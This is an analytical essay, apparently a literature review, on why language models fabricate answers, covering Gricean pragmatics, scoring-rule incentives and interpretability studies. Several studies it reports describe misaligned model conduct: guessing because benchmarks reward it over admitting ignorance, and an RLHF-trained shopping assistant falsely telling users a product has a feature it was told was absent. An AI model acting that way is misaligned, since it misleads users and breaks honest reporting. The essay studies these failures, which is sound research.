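Models trained on more text have a stronger preference for informative, non-redundant answers, as the second premise requires. OLMo-1B outperformed the children on this measure. But the order in which the preferences emerged seems to conflict with the fourth premise, because the smallest models had begun to prefer truthful answers while still at chance on informative ones.

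However, a model can pass the truthfulness items by preferring whatever sounds plausible, and most fabrications sound plausible. For "Where do you live?", the truthful answer is "I live in London" and the untruthful one is "I live on the moon", but a chatbot that told a user it lived in London would be making it up.

A listener who expects people to be informative also reads something into an obvious remark. If a friend says that Anahita thanked her boss and adds "She meant it", you may conclude that Anahita doesn't usually mean it, because otherwise your friend would have no reason to mention it. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied such inferences with about 900 people and ten models. People made them more readily when the speaker added emphasis, as in "And hey, guess what". Mainly the large models did the same, and mostly when they reasoned step by step before answering.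 Chi and colleagues attribute much of the failure to poor knowledge of what is typical. A listener who doesn't know that most thanks are sincere has no reason to find "She meant it" odd, so the failure may not mean that the models lack the expectation itself.

*Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), explains that researchers commonly test models by asking them to pick the right reading of an utterance from a list. This tests only interpretation. A model could interpret utterances well and still answer badly when it had nothing to say, or the reverse.

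In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested models as both speakers and listeners. Three "directors" see different sides of a Lego structure and instruct a "builder", who sees none of them. VanderHoeven and colleagues predict that untrue or irrelevant instructions will cause moves to fail, while instructions with too much or too little information will lead to legal but wrong moves. They report that breaking different maxims does predict distinct kinds of failure.

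In a first test with nothing hidden, a single builder completed 92% or 93% of the structure, depending on the model. When directors gave the instructions, still with nothing hidden, the figure was 40% or 46%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the single builder also had a tool that suggested correct moves. Still, these models had the information and often failed to convey it usefully, which is hard to reconcile with a well-learned maxim of Quantity.

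### What post-training adds

For the third premise, Miehling and colleagues cite an account of how Google trained its LaMDA model. When LaMDA answered "What is your favorite island in the world?" with something like "I don't know", human raters often marked it down. The answer was accurate, since the model had no favourite island, but the raters preferred a reply that sounded like a person's. This is one anecdote about one model, and the question was about a preference rather than a fact, but it shows how training could create pressure to be informative without anyone intending it. Rewards for length and detail might create the same pressure on a larger scale.

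But post-training can also discourage guessing. GPT-5-mini, which declined many of the SimpleQA questions, comes from the same company as o4-mini, which guessed at nearly all of them. The third premise therefore holds for some rewards, and a developer can choose others.

### Form without knowledge

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, offer the most useful evidence on the fourth premise, because their main model had no post-training. They trained it from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. Then they gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, and 92 of real events with an invented detail added. In one of the altered descriptions, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying.

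Perplexity, which is higher for text to which a model assigns a lower probability, averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. The full descriptions of real events appeared at most once in the training text, so memorised sentences don't explain the difference. The model had evidently learned something about which people did what.

The model did not use this distinction to express doubt. Phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions but only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to polite conventions in the training text, in which officials declare "This foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail. They treat the gap as only suggestive because the figures come from seven stages of a single training run. They also tested seven English and Japanese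 models. Of the eight models, six distinguished real history from invented history, but none learned to express uncertainty when it should have.

These models were small, with at most 1.56 billion parameters, and assigning a low probability to an invented battle is different from detecting that one doesn't know the date of a real one. Even so, the results suggest that the fourth premise needs correcting, because the models had some of the relevant knowledge and all of the usual phrases but lacked a connection between the two.

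The same results also count against the first premise, at least for this kind of text. Professions of ignorance are common in classical Chinese, and the model produced them too, but in the wrong places. Imitating whatever usually comes next is enough to explain that, without any preference for informative replies.

Something similar may happen in modern prose. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 150 argumentative texts by human writers with 75 by models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models used twice the human rate of phrases that sound hesitant but identify no particular doubt, and they used more rhetoric relative to signs of evidence. However, the prompts told the models, but not the human writers, to engage honestly with uncertainty, which could explain some of the extra hesitation. Bakhshi also counted stylistic features without checking whether the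 claims were true.

Judging Quality by style has its own risk, because a well-made fabrication sounds reliable. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used one model to rate about 1.1 million replies that it and two other models had written to questions from Reddit. A reply satisfied Quality if it seemed genuine and reliable, whether or not it was correct. Two human checkers accepted 94% and 92% of the Quality ratings, but only 71% and 82% of the ratings for Quantity. People seem to agree readily about what sounds reliable.

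If false information is not information, as Grice later wrote, then an invented date only appears to meet Quantity. The conclusion that the model meets Quantity but fails Quality is therefore better put as a claim about appearances. The model produces what an informative speaker would produce, and the listener can't see that it has no basis.

### A year, a decade or silence

Even if models do favour informative answers, an illustration with invented numbers suggests that their choices alone would not show it.

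A user asks when something happened. The exact year is worth 10 if it is right, and the model is 30% sure of it. The decade is worth 3, and the model is 90% sure. Silence is worth 0, and any error costs c. The expected values are:

year: 10 × 0.3 − 0.7c = 3 − 0.7c

decade: 3 × 0.9 − 0.1c = 2.7 − 0.1c

| Cost of an error (c) | Year | Decade | Silence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0 | Year |
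| 1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0 | Decade |
| 30 | −18.0 | −0.3 | 0 | Silence |

The model should name the year if c is below 0.5, give the decade if c is between 0.5 and 27, and say nothing if c is higher. Silence is the best choice only when the penalty is that high, because the decade is a fairly safe answer. Without the decade as an option, silence would be better than the year once c passed about 4.3.

Two models can both name the year even though their penalties for error differ. The first values the answers at 10 and 3 and sets the error penalty, c, at only 0.4. The second values them at 100 and 30 and sets c at 4, which is ten times the first model's penalty and four times that of the model in the table that gave the decade. The second model still names the year because it values informative answers so highly. Multiplying all the values and c by the same number doesn't change which option is best,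 so these two models will make the same choice on every question, however sure they are.

From a record of guesses, an experimenter can therefore infer only how much eagerness to inform weighs against concern about error, not whether the guesses come from strong eagerness or weak concern. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to change something that affects only one of them.

### What the view predicts

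What the listener already knows is a good candidate. Suppose the model that gave the decade at c = 1 is instead asked, "In which year of the 1870s did it happen?" Repeating the decade is now worth nothing, and the year is worth 7 because the listener already has the part that was worth 3. If the decade in the question is correct, the model's chance of naming the correct year rises slightly, from 30% to a third. The expected value of naming a year is 7 × 1/3 − 2/3, or about 1.7, which is better than staying silent. So a model that previously gave only the decade now guesses the year, though it has little more information than before and the penalty for an error is the same.

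The model guesses because its safe answer, the decade, has become redundant. The slight gain in confidence would not have been enough on its own, since a decade still worth 3 would outscore the guess by 3.0 to 2.7.

The rival explanations do not by themselves predict this switch. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to how rarely a fact appears in the training text and to what tests reward, and neither has changed. A model that is wrongly confident about the year should name it in both cases. A model that produces answers without regard to truth should do the same, unless it also favors answers that seem helpful, in which case it too is under pressure to be informative.

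The view similarly predicts that models will become more inclined to invent an answer as unanswerable questions pile up, even if the questions get no harder, because each repeated "I don't know" tells the listener less. It also predicts that some fabrications will come with internal signs of doubt, because the model gives a specific answer despite its low confidence. Such signs would count against the explanation that the model misjudged what it knew in those cases, but not against scoring rules as the cause, because a model that learned to guess from the way tests are scored would show the same doubt.

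## The case that statistics and scoring rules are enough

In a paper that appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues attribute fabrication to two causes, neither of which involves what listeners want from a reply. They argue that learning to predict text leads a base model to state falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true. They also argue that later training doesn't remove the habit because developers judge their models by tests on which a guess scores better than an admission of ignorance. If these two causes are enough to explain fabrication, there is no need to suppose that models have learned a norm of conversation.

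### Recognising valid text and producing it

Kalai and colleagues set out to show that a model that predicts text well after a realistic amount of training must still be wrong about some things. A model could avoid errors if either condition were dropped. One that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, and neither would one that only recited true sentences from its training text, but both would be bad at predicting text. A perfect predictor of error-free text would also make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of training text.

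They compare writing with an easier task, telling valid text from errors. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in real writing, and half are errors picked at random. "I don't know" counts as valid. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every text a probability. It accepts a text as valid if that probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

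error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − (valid texts / possible errors) − calibration gap

A model can go wrong on the quiz by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors. Each makes up 1/2,000 of the quiz, but the model accepts an error only if its probability of writing that error is above 1/1,000. So the model writes each error it accepts more than twice as often as that error appears on the quiz.

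Rejected valid texts lead to errors less directly. A calibrated model gives low-probability texts, as a group, about the same share of its output as they have in real writing. Valid texts can fill only a little of that share, because there are few of them in the group and each has a low probability, so errors must fill the rest.

The first correction term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real writing those texts make up. Kalai and colleagues expect this gap to be small after pretraining. If it were large, the model could predict better by scaling all those probabilities up or down, and training would tend to make that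 change.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, cannot answer "I don't know", and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates but not for the true date, which makes up half the quiz, so the model's error rate on the quiz is 50%. The calibration gap is zero because the model accepts nothing. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate when generating a date, 364/365, is almost the same.

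A model that always said "I don't know" would escape the bound, but only because it would have a very large calibration gap, with all its probability on a reply that nobody writes in this example. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't both predict this kind of text well and avoid errors. It doesn't show that chatbots must fabricate, because post-training can make a model's answers more reliable while making it worse at predicting text. OpenAI's preprint points out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know".

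### Facts seen only once

How often a model errs on the quiz depends on what it has to learn. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model makes few mistakes. Counting the letters in a word is hard for a model that reads tokens instead of letters. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen.

For such arbitrary facts, the *Nature* paper extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). A base model's error rate on these facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

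The result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them are each the only one of its species on the list, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, if many birthdays are mentioned only once, many others are probably not mentioned at all, and the model can only guess those. The result can therefore hold even if the model remembers the facts it saw once.

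The exact theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts the calibration gap and two other terms from the 20%. The first term is about half a percentage point for birthdays. The second depends on the number of training examples and is about 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. Before subtracting the calibration gap, the guaranteed minimum error rate is therefore about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, given enough examples, a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the share of facts seen once.

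The theory fits some familiar cases, such as country capitals, which appear many times in training text and which models rarely get wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship. Invented references fit less well. Books and articles tend to be mentioned more than once, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false ones. Yet invented references are among the best-known fabrications. The *Nature* paper suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That may be right, but the count of rare facts would still explain little about a central case, and other causes could contribute.

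The result also bears on the first premise of the informativeness argument, that written text contains little admitted ignorance. Kalai and colleagues derive errors even if the training text contains plenty of it. But the amount matters, because their count of facts seen once excludes statements of ignorance. If "nobody knows" replaced some of the birthdays that appear only once in the text, the minimum error rate would be lower. People's habit of writing mainly about what they know can therefore increase fabrication even if the model learns no norm from it.

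### Why a guess beats silence

Post-training is supposed to remove such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. OpenAI gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday. The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while admitting ignorance guarantees zero.

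The same rule discourages vague answers. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in written exams, and note that a bluff tends to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". If the grader requires a date, an answer that gives only the season earns nothing, even if it is right.

The classic remedy is to take marks off for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

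p − (1 − p) × L

To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, the examiner sets

L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2.) A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

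| Threshold (t) | Penalty (L) | Average score of a 60% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An examiner can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a point and errors earn nothing, the best strategy is again to answer only when more than 75% sure. Several human exams have used such schemes, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

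Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. A model that knows the penalty can guess only when guessing is harmless.

### What the tests reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, including tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues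 add that model graders sometimes accept wrong answers when the answers are long.

Even a test designed to record abstention can reward guessing. Wei and colleagues wrote SimpleQA so that an ideal model would not answer questions it wasn't confident about. But Kalai and colleagues note that developers often report only the share of correct answers, and by that measure o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini despite making more than three times as many errors. If each error were penalized by one point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

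The gap in accuracy also depends on willingness to guess. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. A sentence about scoring was enough to make GPT-5-mini give answers it had been withholding, and only about one in ten of them was right.

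### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring rules would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces fabrication. They put all the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When using the method, a model wrote two independent answers and judged whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first. Otherwise, it abstained.

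The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The share of wrong answers is the share of correct answers minus the score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct: alone → with check | Wrong: alone → with check | Score with a penalty of 1: alone → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
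| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but every model lost accuracy. Developers would reject it if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they subtracted a point for each error.

When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The comparison at zero penalty slightly favors the check, because the model then chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and the gains were only one or two percentage points. Stating a penalty of 1 also helped the models without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models did adjust to the penalty.

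Even with the right incentive stated in the question, the models didn't adjust enough and still guessed too much. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the attempted answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. Kalai and colleagues read this as overconfidence, but it could also be a habit of answering that the instruction didn't overcome.

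The experiment concerns what scoring rules encourage developers to choose. It doesn't show that scoring rules made these models guess in the first place.

### Whether scores shape the models

Developers usually read a leaderboard score after training a model, and the score doesn't itself change the model. OpenAI grants that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with the scores in mind, so the scores influence models indirectly. This is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the influence is.

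Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes this kind of selection from a more direct route, in which developers use a benchmark's questions, such as the mathematics problems in GSM8K, for reinforcement learning. Any response without the right number earns zero reward, so training never favours declining to answer. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on GSM8K made models more likely to call software tools they didn't have, even though the training involved no tools. This suggests that a habit of always producing something can spread from mathematics to other tasks. However, the problem also grew when the experimenters merely prompted a model to reason. Rewards can explain that only if earlier training had already linked the habit to reasoning.

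Benchmarks may not be the only incentive to fabricate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models learn human raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, so a plausible invention can score higher than an honest admission of ignorance. If so, correcting the benchmarks would leave part of the incentive in place.

Ravikumar also considers the objection that developers don't need new benchmarks, because training for honesty has already made models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google better at abstaining. He replies that such training helps when a model detects its own uncertainty but not when it is confidently wrong. He presents this as a conjecture and says he would change his mind if a model trained for honesty, without any reform of scoring, got below 10% error on a suitable test of abstention. The release of GPT-5-mini also shows that accuracy scores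 don't determine what developers do, although they may still put cautious models at a disadvantage.

Penalizing errors can also cause problems, because it can favor models that rarely answer. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models. With a penalty of 1 per error, GPT-4o fell from second place to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. A model that never answered would have beaten all eight. Ravikumar accepts that such a model could deserve first place under that penalty, but it would give users no information. He therefore proposes ranking models at a range of penalties and reporting how often each one abstains.

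### Scores and norms of talk

Right-or-wrong scoring is a pressure to be informative in the broad sense, because it favours a specific claim over a vaguer one or silence. Kalai and colleagues attribute this pressure to the way people grade models, while on the informativeness view it comes from norms of conversation learned from text. A model could learn to guess from grading without any sense of what a listener already knows. Only the conversational norms give it a reason to start guessing once its safe answer has become redundant, as in the 1870s example. A grader who wants the exact year gives no credit for "the 1870s" whether or not the question already mentions it.

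One example in the preprint is hard to explain with a simple version of the informativeness view. A user asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday with the instruction "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The user had asked for an answer only if it was known, so a cooperative speaker who didn't know the date had no reason to give one. A trained habit of guessing explains this more easily than sensitivity to what the user wanted, although a habit of sounding informative would explain it too.

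In ordinary use, however, nobody states a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with unstated scoring have the advantage of being closer to real requests. A model then has to infer from the situation how exact its answer should be and how much a mistake would matter, much as the people in Paris and Lille did when strangers asked them the time. Kalai and colleagues cite Grice on this point and leave hedging, omitting details and asking the user questions for later work. Ravikumar likewise limits his proposal to questions with a single checkable answer, and notes that much of the unreliability people encounter occurs outside such questions.

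Unrequested detail is the clearest gap in this explanation. In another example from the preprint, the question was only "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" ChatGPT gave a false title and added that he completed it in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon. DeepSeek added Harvard and 2005, and Llama added MIT and 2007. All three years were wrong, and only ChatGPT named the right university. A grader checking the title would give no credit for the added universities or years.

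Pretraining may explain some of the added detail, because people often mention a dissertation together with a year and a university. But scoring alone would lead a model to give only the title. To fit longer answers into their framework, Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. Under that rule, a model that added ten independent details, each 90% likely to be true, would have only a 35% chance of getting them all right.

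## The cases from indifference to truth and from misjudged knowledge

The chatbots that invented a title for Kalai's dissertation also added universities and years that nobody had asked for. Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* describes people who do much the same. Unlike a liar, who inserts one falsehood at a chosen point and has to fit it to the truths around it, a bullshitter is free to fake the context as well.

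### Indifference to truth

Frankfurt defines the essence of bullshit as "indifference to how things really are". Honest speakers say what they believe to be true and liars say what they believe to be false, so both have to keep track of the facts. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, and some of it may be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy and still be fake because of how it was made.

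He also explains that bullshit is so common because people cannot avoid it when they have to talk about things they don't understand. It therefore increases whenever their obligations or opportunities to speak exceed their knowledge. Petrocelli's experiments fit this explanation, since people with no information gave more careless reasons when nobody had excused them from answering. In people, then, pressure to be informative can produce indifference to truth, so the two explanations need not compete.

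Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply Frankfurt's idea to language models and reach a conclusion that competes with the informativeness view. They define soft bullshit as speech or text produced without concern for its truth. Hard bullshit also misleads the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its developers built it to write like a person and it only appears to be trying to describe the world. They hold this view even though many of its answers are correct, because true sentences are often likely continuations of a text and human bullshitters are often right too.

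If the argument from indifference is correct, the informativeness view fails, because a system that isn't trying to convey information cannot be following the maxim of Quantity. It would write a date because one usually comes next, just as it would a comma.

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, goes further, arguing that a model has no concept of truth to disregard, so its indifference is built in. He attributes this to the lack of any internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false. Human bullshitters, by contrast, understand the norm of truthfulness they ignore and could follow it if they wished.

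One reply is that a system can reproduce the pattern of a norm without intending anything. Language models make verbs agree with their subjects, and we need not suppose that they intend to write correctly. They could likewise favour replies that add to what the user already knows. The informativeness view requires only this pattern, and experimenters can test for it by varying what the user knows. The account given by Hicks and colleagues is compatible with this view, since they compare ChatGPT's training to artificial selection and allow that selection can give a system something like goals. They think ChatGPT's goal is to pass for a normal conversation partner. Normal conversation partners tell each other new things, so a system selected to resemble one could pick up that habit too.

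The same reply applies to truth. A model could follow the maxim of Quality without caring about evidence if it made claims only when an internal estimate of their truth was high. Whether models are indifferent to truth is then an empirical question.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, set out to measure it. They ask what outcomes a model's behaviour favours, which they call its effective intent, and how it represents reality internally, its effective belief. To estimate belief, they put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to "true". They then record whether the model claims in conversation that the statement is true or false. The Bullshit Index is based on the correlation, r, between beliefs and claims:

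r = (mean belief when claiming "true" − mean belief when claiming "false") / standard deviation of beliefs × √(q(1 − q))

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where q is the share of statements the model claims are true.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims instead that the first and third are true and the others false, r drops to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. A model that claimed the opposite of everything it believed would have an r of −0.99 and an index of 0.01. That low index is consistent with Frankfurt's view that a liar is not indifferent to the truth. However, the index codes every claim as true or false, so it cannot show whether a model declines to answer when it should.

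Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the replies that evaluators like. In their main experiment, a model acts as a shopping assistant for a user who wants a product with a certain feature. The model is told that the cheapest product has the feature, that it lacks the feature, or nothing either way. The table shows what Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta, told users before and after this training.

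| Model's information | Claimed the feature was present | Expressed uncertainty | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29 on its scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues found that the main change was a weaker tendency to report the facts, rather than greater confusion about them. The share of replies with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%.

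The training seems to have favoured good news over information. Definite claims about the unmentioned feature rose from 38% to 90% of replies, which on its own would also support the informativeness view. But claims that the feature was absent became rarer, even though "it doesn't have 5G" is as definite as "it has 5G". When the model had been told that the feature was absent, it often replaced a true and informative answer with a false one.

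Liang and colleagues also counted four forms of bullshit:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance.
- Paltering uses true statements to mislead.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest".
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

Unverified claims are the most relevant to fabrication, although some may be true. They increased by 55.6% in the shopping experiment and by 9.4% in a broader test with 100 kinds of AI assistant. Paltering, which misleads without stating a falsehood, is a different problem. Empty rhetoric and weasel words also increased in the shopping experiment, by 39.8% and 26.8%. Both give the listener less information, so a general pressure to be informative should have made them less common.

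The counts are fairly rough, because a language model made them and the category boundaries are unclear. The model's labels matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The training experiments used small models and rewarded immediate satisfaction. They show what such a reward can do, but the results may not apply to every developer's training.

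### A circuit for known and unknown names

On the misjudged-knowledge view, a model does adjust its answers to the knowledge it has, but its assessment of that knowledge is sometimes wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a second network to imitate much of the model's computation using "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features influence one another, then tested the resulting hypotheses by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

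When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it completed the sentence with "pickleball". The researchers had no reason to think Batkin was a sportsman, and a model that only continues text has to guess. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball". On this account, post-training has made the model decline by default, and recognising the subject turns that default off.

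To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features while asking about Batkin. Claude then named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features while asking about Jordan, Claude sometimes responded with words such as "Underspecified".

The circuit can also misfire without intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined to answer. The question about Karpathy had weakly activated some of the known-answer features, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline that question too. Claude had apparently recognised Karpathy's name and treated this as a sign that it knew the answer.

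Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some internal signals responded almost only to one group or the other. Strengthening an "unknown" signal made the smaller chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening a "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. They found these signals in the base model, so post-training had probably connected these existing signals to refusal. The pattern was similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

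Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They needed very strong interventions to get interesting effects, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The circuit explains why the model fails to refuse, but not why it makes a specific claim instead. In the Batkin case, it did so because the user had asked for a sport in one word. In the Karpathy case, Claude could have said only that Karpathy has written about deep learning. When the model doesn't refuse, pressure to be informative could still determine whether it gives a vague answer or an invented one.

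### Signs of ignorance that models don't act on

Models' internal signals often differ between what they know and what they don't, which would be unexpected if they fabricated because they mistook the unknown for the known. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares real and invented names in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. The model predicted specific heights for both Mount Cook and the fictional Mount Silverhorn, and the entropy of its predictions was similar, at 2.14 and 2.36. But real names such as Tesla activated related facts inside the model, while invented names activated only fragments of the names themselves.

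*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports a wider gap in Bielik, a family of Polish models. Simple statistics of the models' internal activity separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Yet the models said "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers. Misjudged familiarity can hardly explain the answers they invented about unfamiliar names. It may explain some of the errors about familiar ones, because recognising a name was a poor guide to whether the models knew the facts. The familiarity signal was strong at every model size, but the number of familiar athletes about whom the models were reliable rose from 0 to 19 of 42 as the models got larger.

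Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for where this information gets lost. They gave ten open models questions that were answerable or unanswerable, for example because a necessary document was missing. Just before each reply, they compared the model's score for the likeliest word to begin an answer with that for the likeliest word to begin an admission of ignorance. In 97.6% of cases, the difference, or margin, correctly predicted whether the model would answer. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but for 27% of them it still favoured answering.

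Nguyen and colleagues traced how each of a model's layers changed the margin. The running total favoured an answer through the first 80% of the layers, both when the model ended up declining and when it answered wrongly. It then fell sharply in the cases where the model declined. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which a model declines by default, since here the model leans towards answering and a late correction sometimes stops it. The conflict may be partly due to method, because early layers could prepare a refusal in a form that doesn't yet affect the scores of particular words.

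The components' roles are also less clear than their labels suggest. Removing the components that Nguyen and colleagues call commitment-promoting caused more switches from declining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%). If these components simply pushed the model to answer, removing them should have had the opposite effect. They seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart.

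Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to answer, using only the activity of these components. It decided correctly 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models did, and wrongly declined 13% of answerable questions, compared with the models' 32%. The researchers conclude that the failure is in control, not knowledge. The models contained enough information for a better judgement, even if a defender of the misjudged-knowledge view could reply that the final margin is the model's judgement and is wrong in these cases.

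Both the informativeness view and the scoring explanation predict this kind of internal doubt. The study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones.

### Facts that models know but don't use

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that do have answers. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists, then added a fact to each that ruled one out. One question is whether a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may answer "Einstein" because it associates him so strongly with relativity that it overlooks the "not".

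They also asked about the deciding facts separately. The table gives results with little or no reasoning before the answer.

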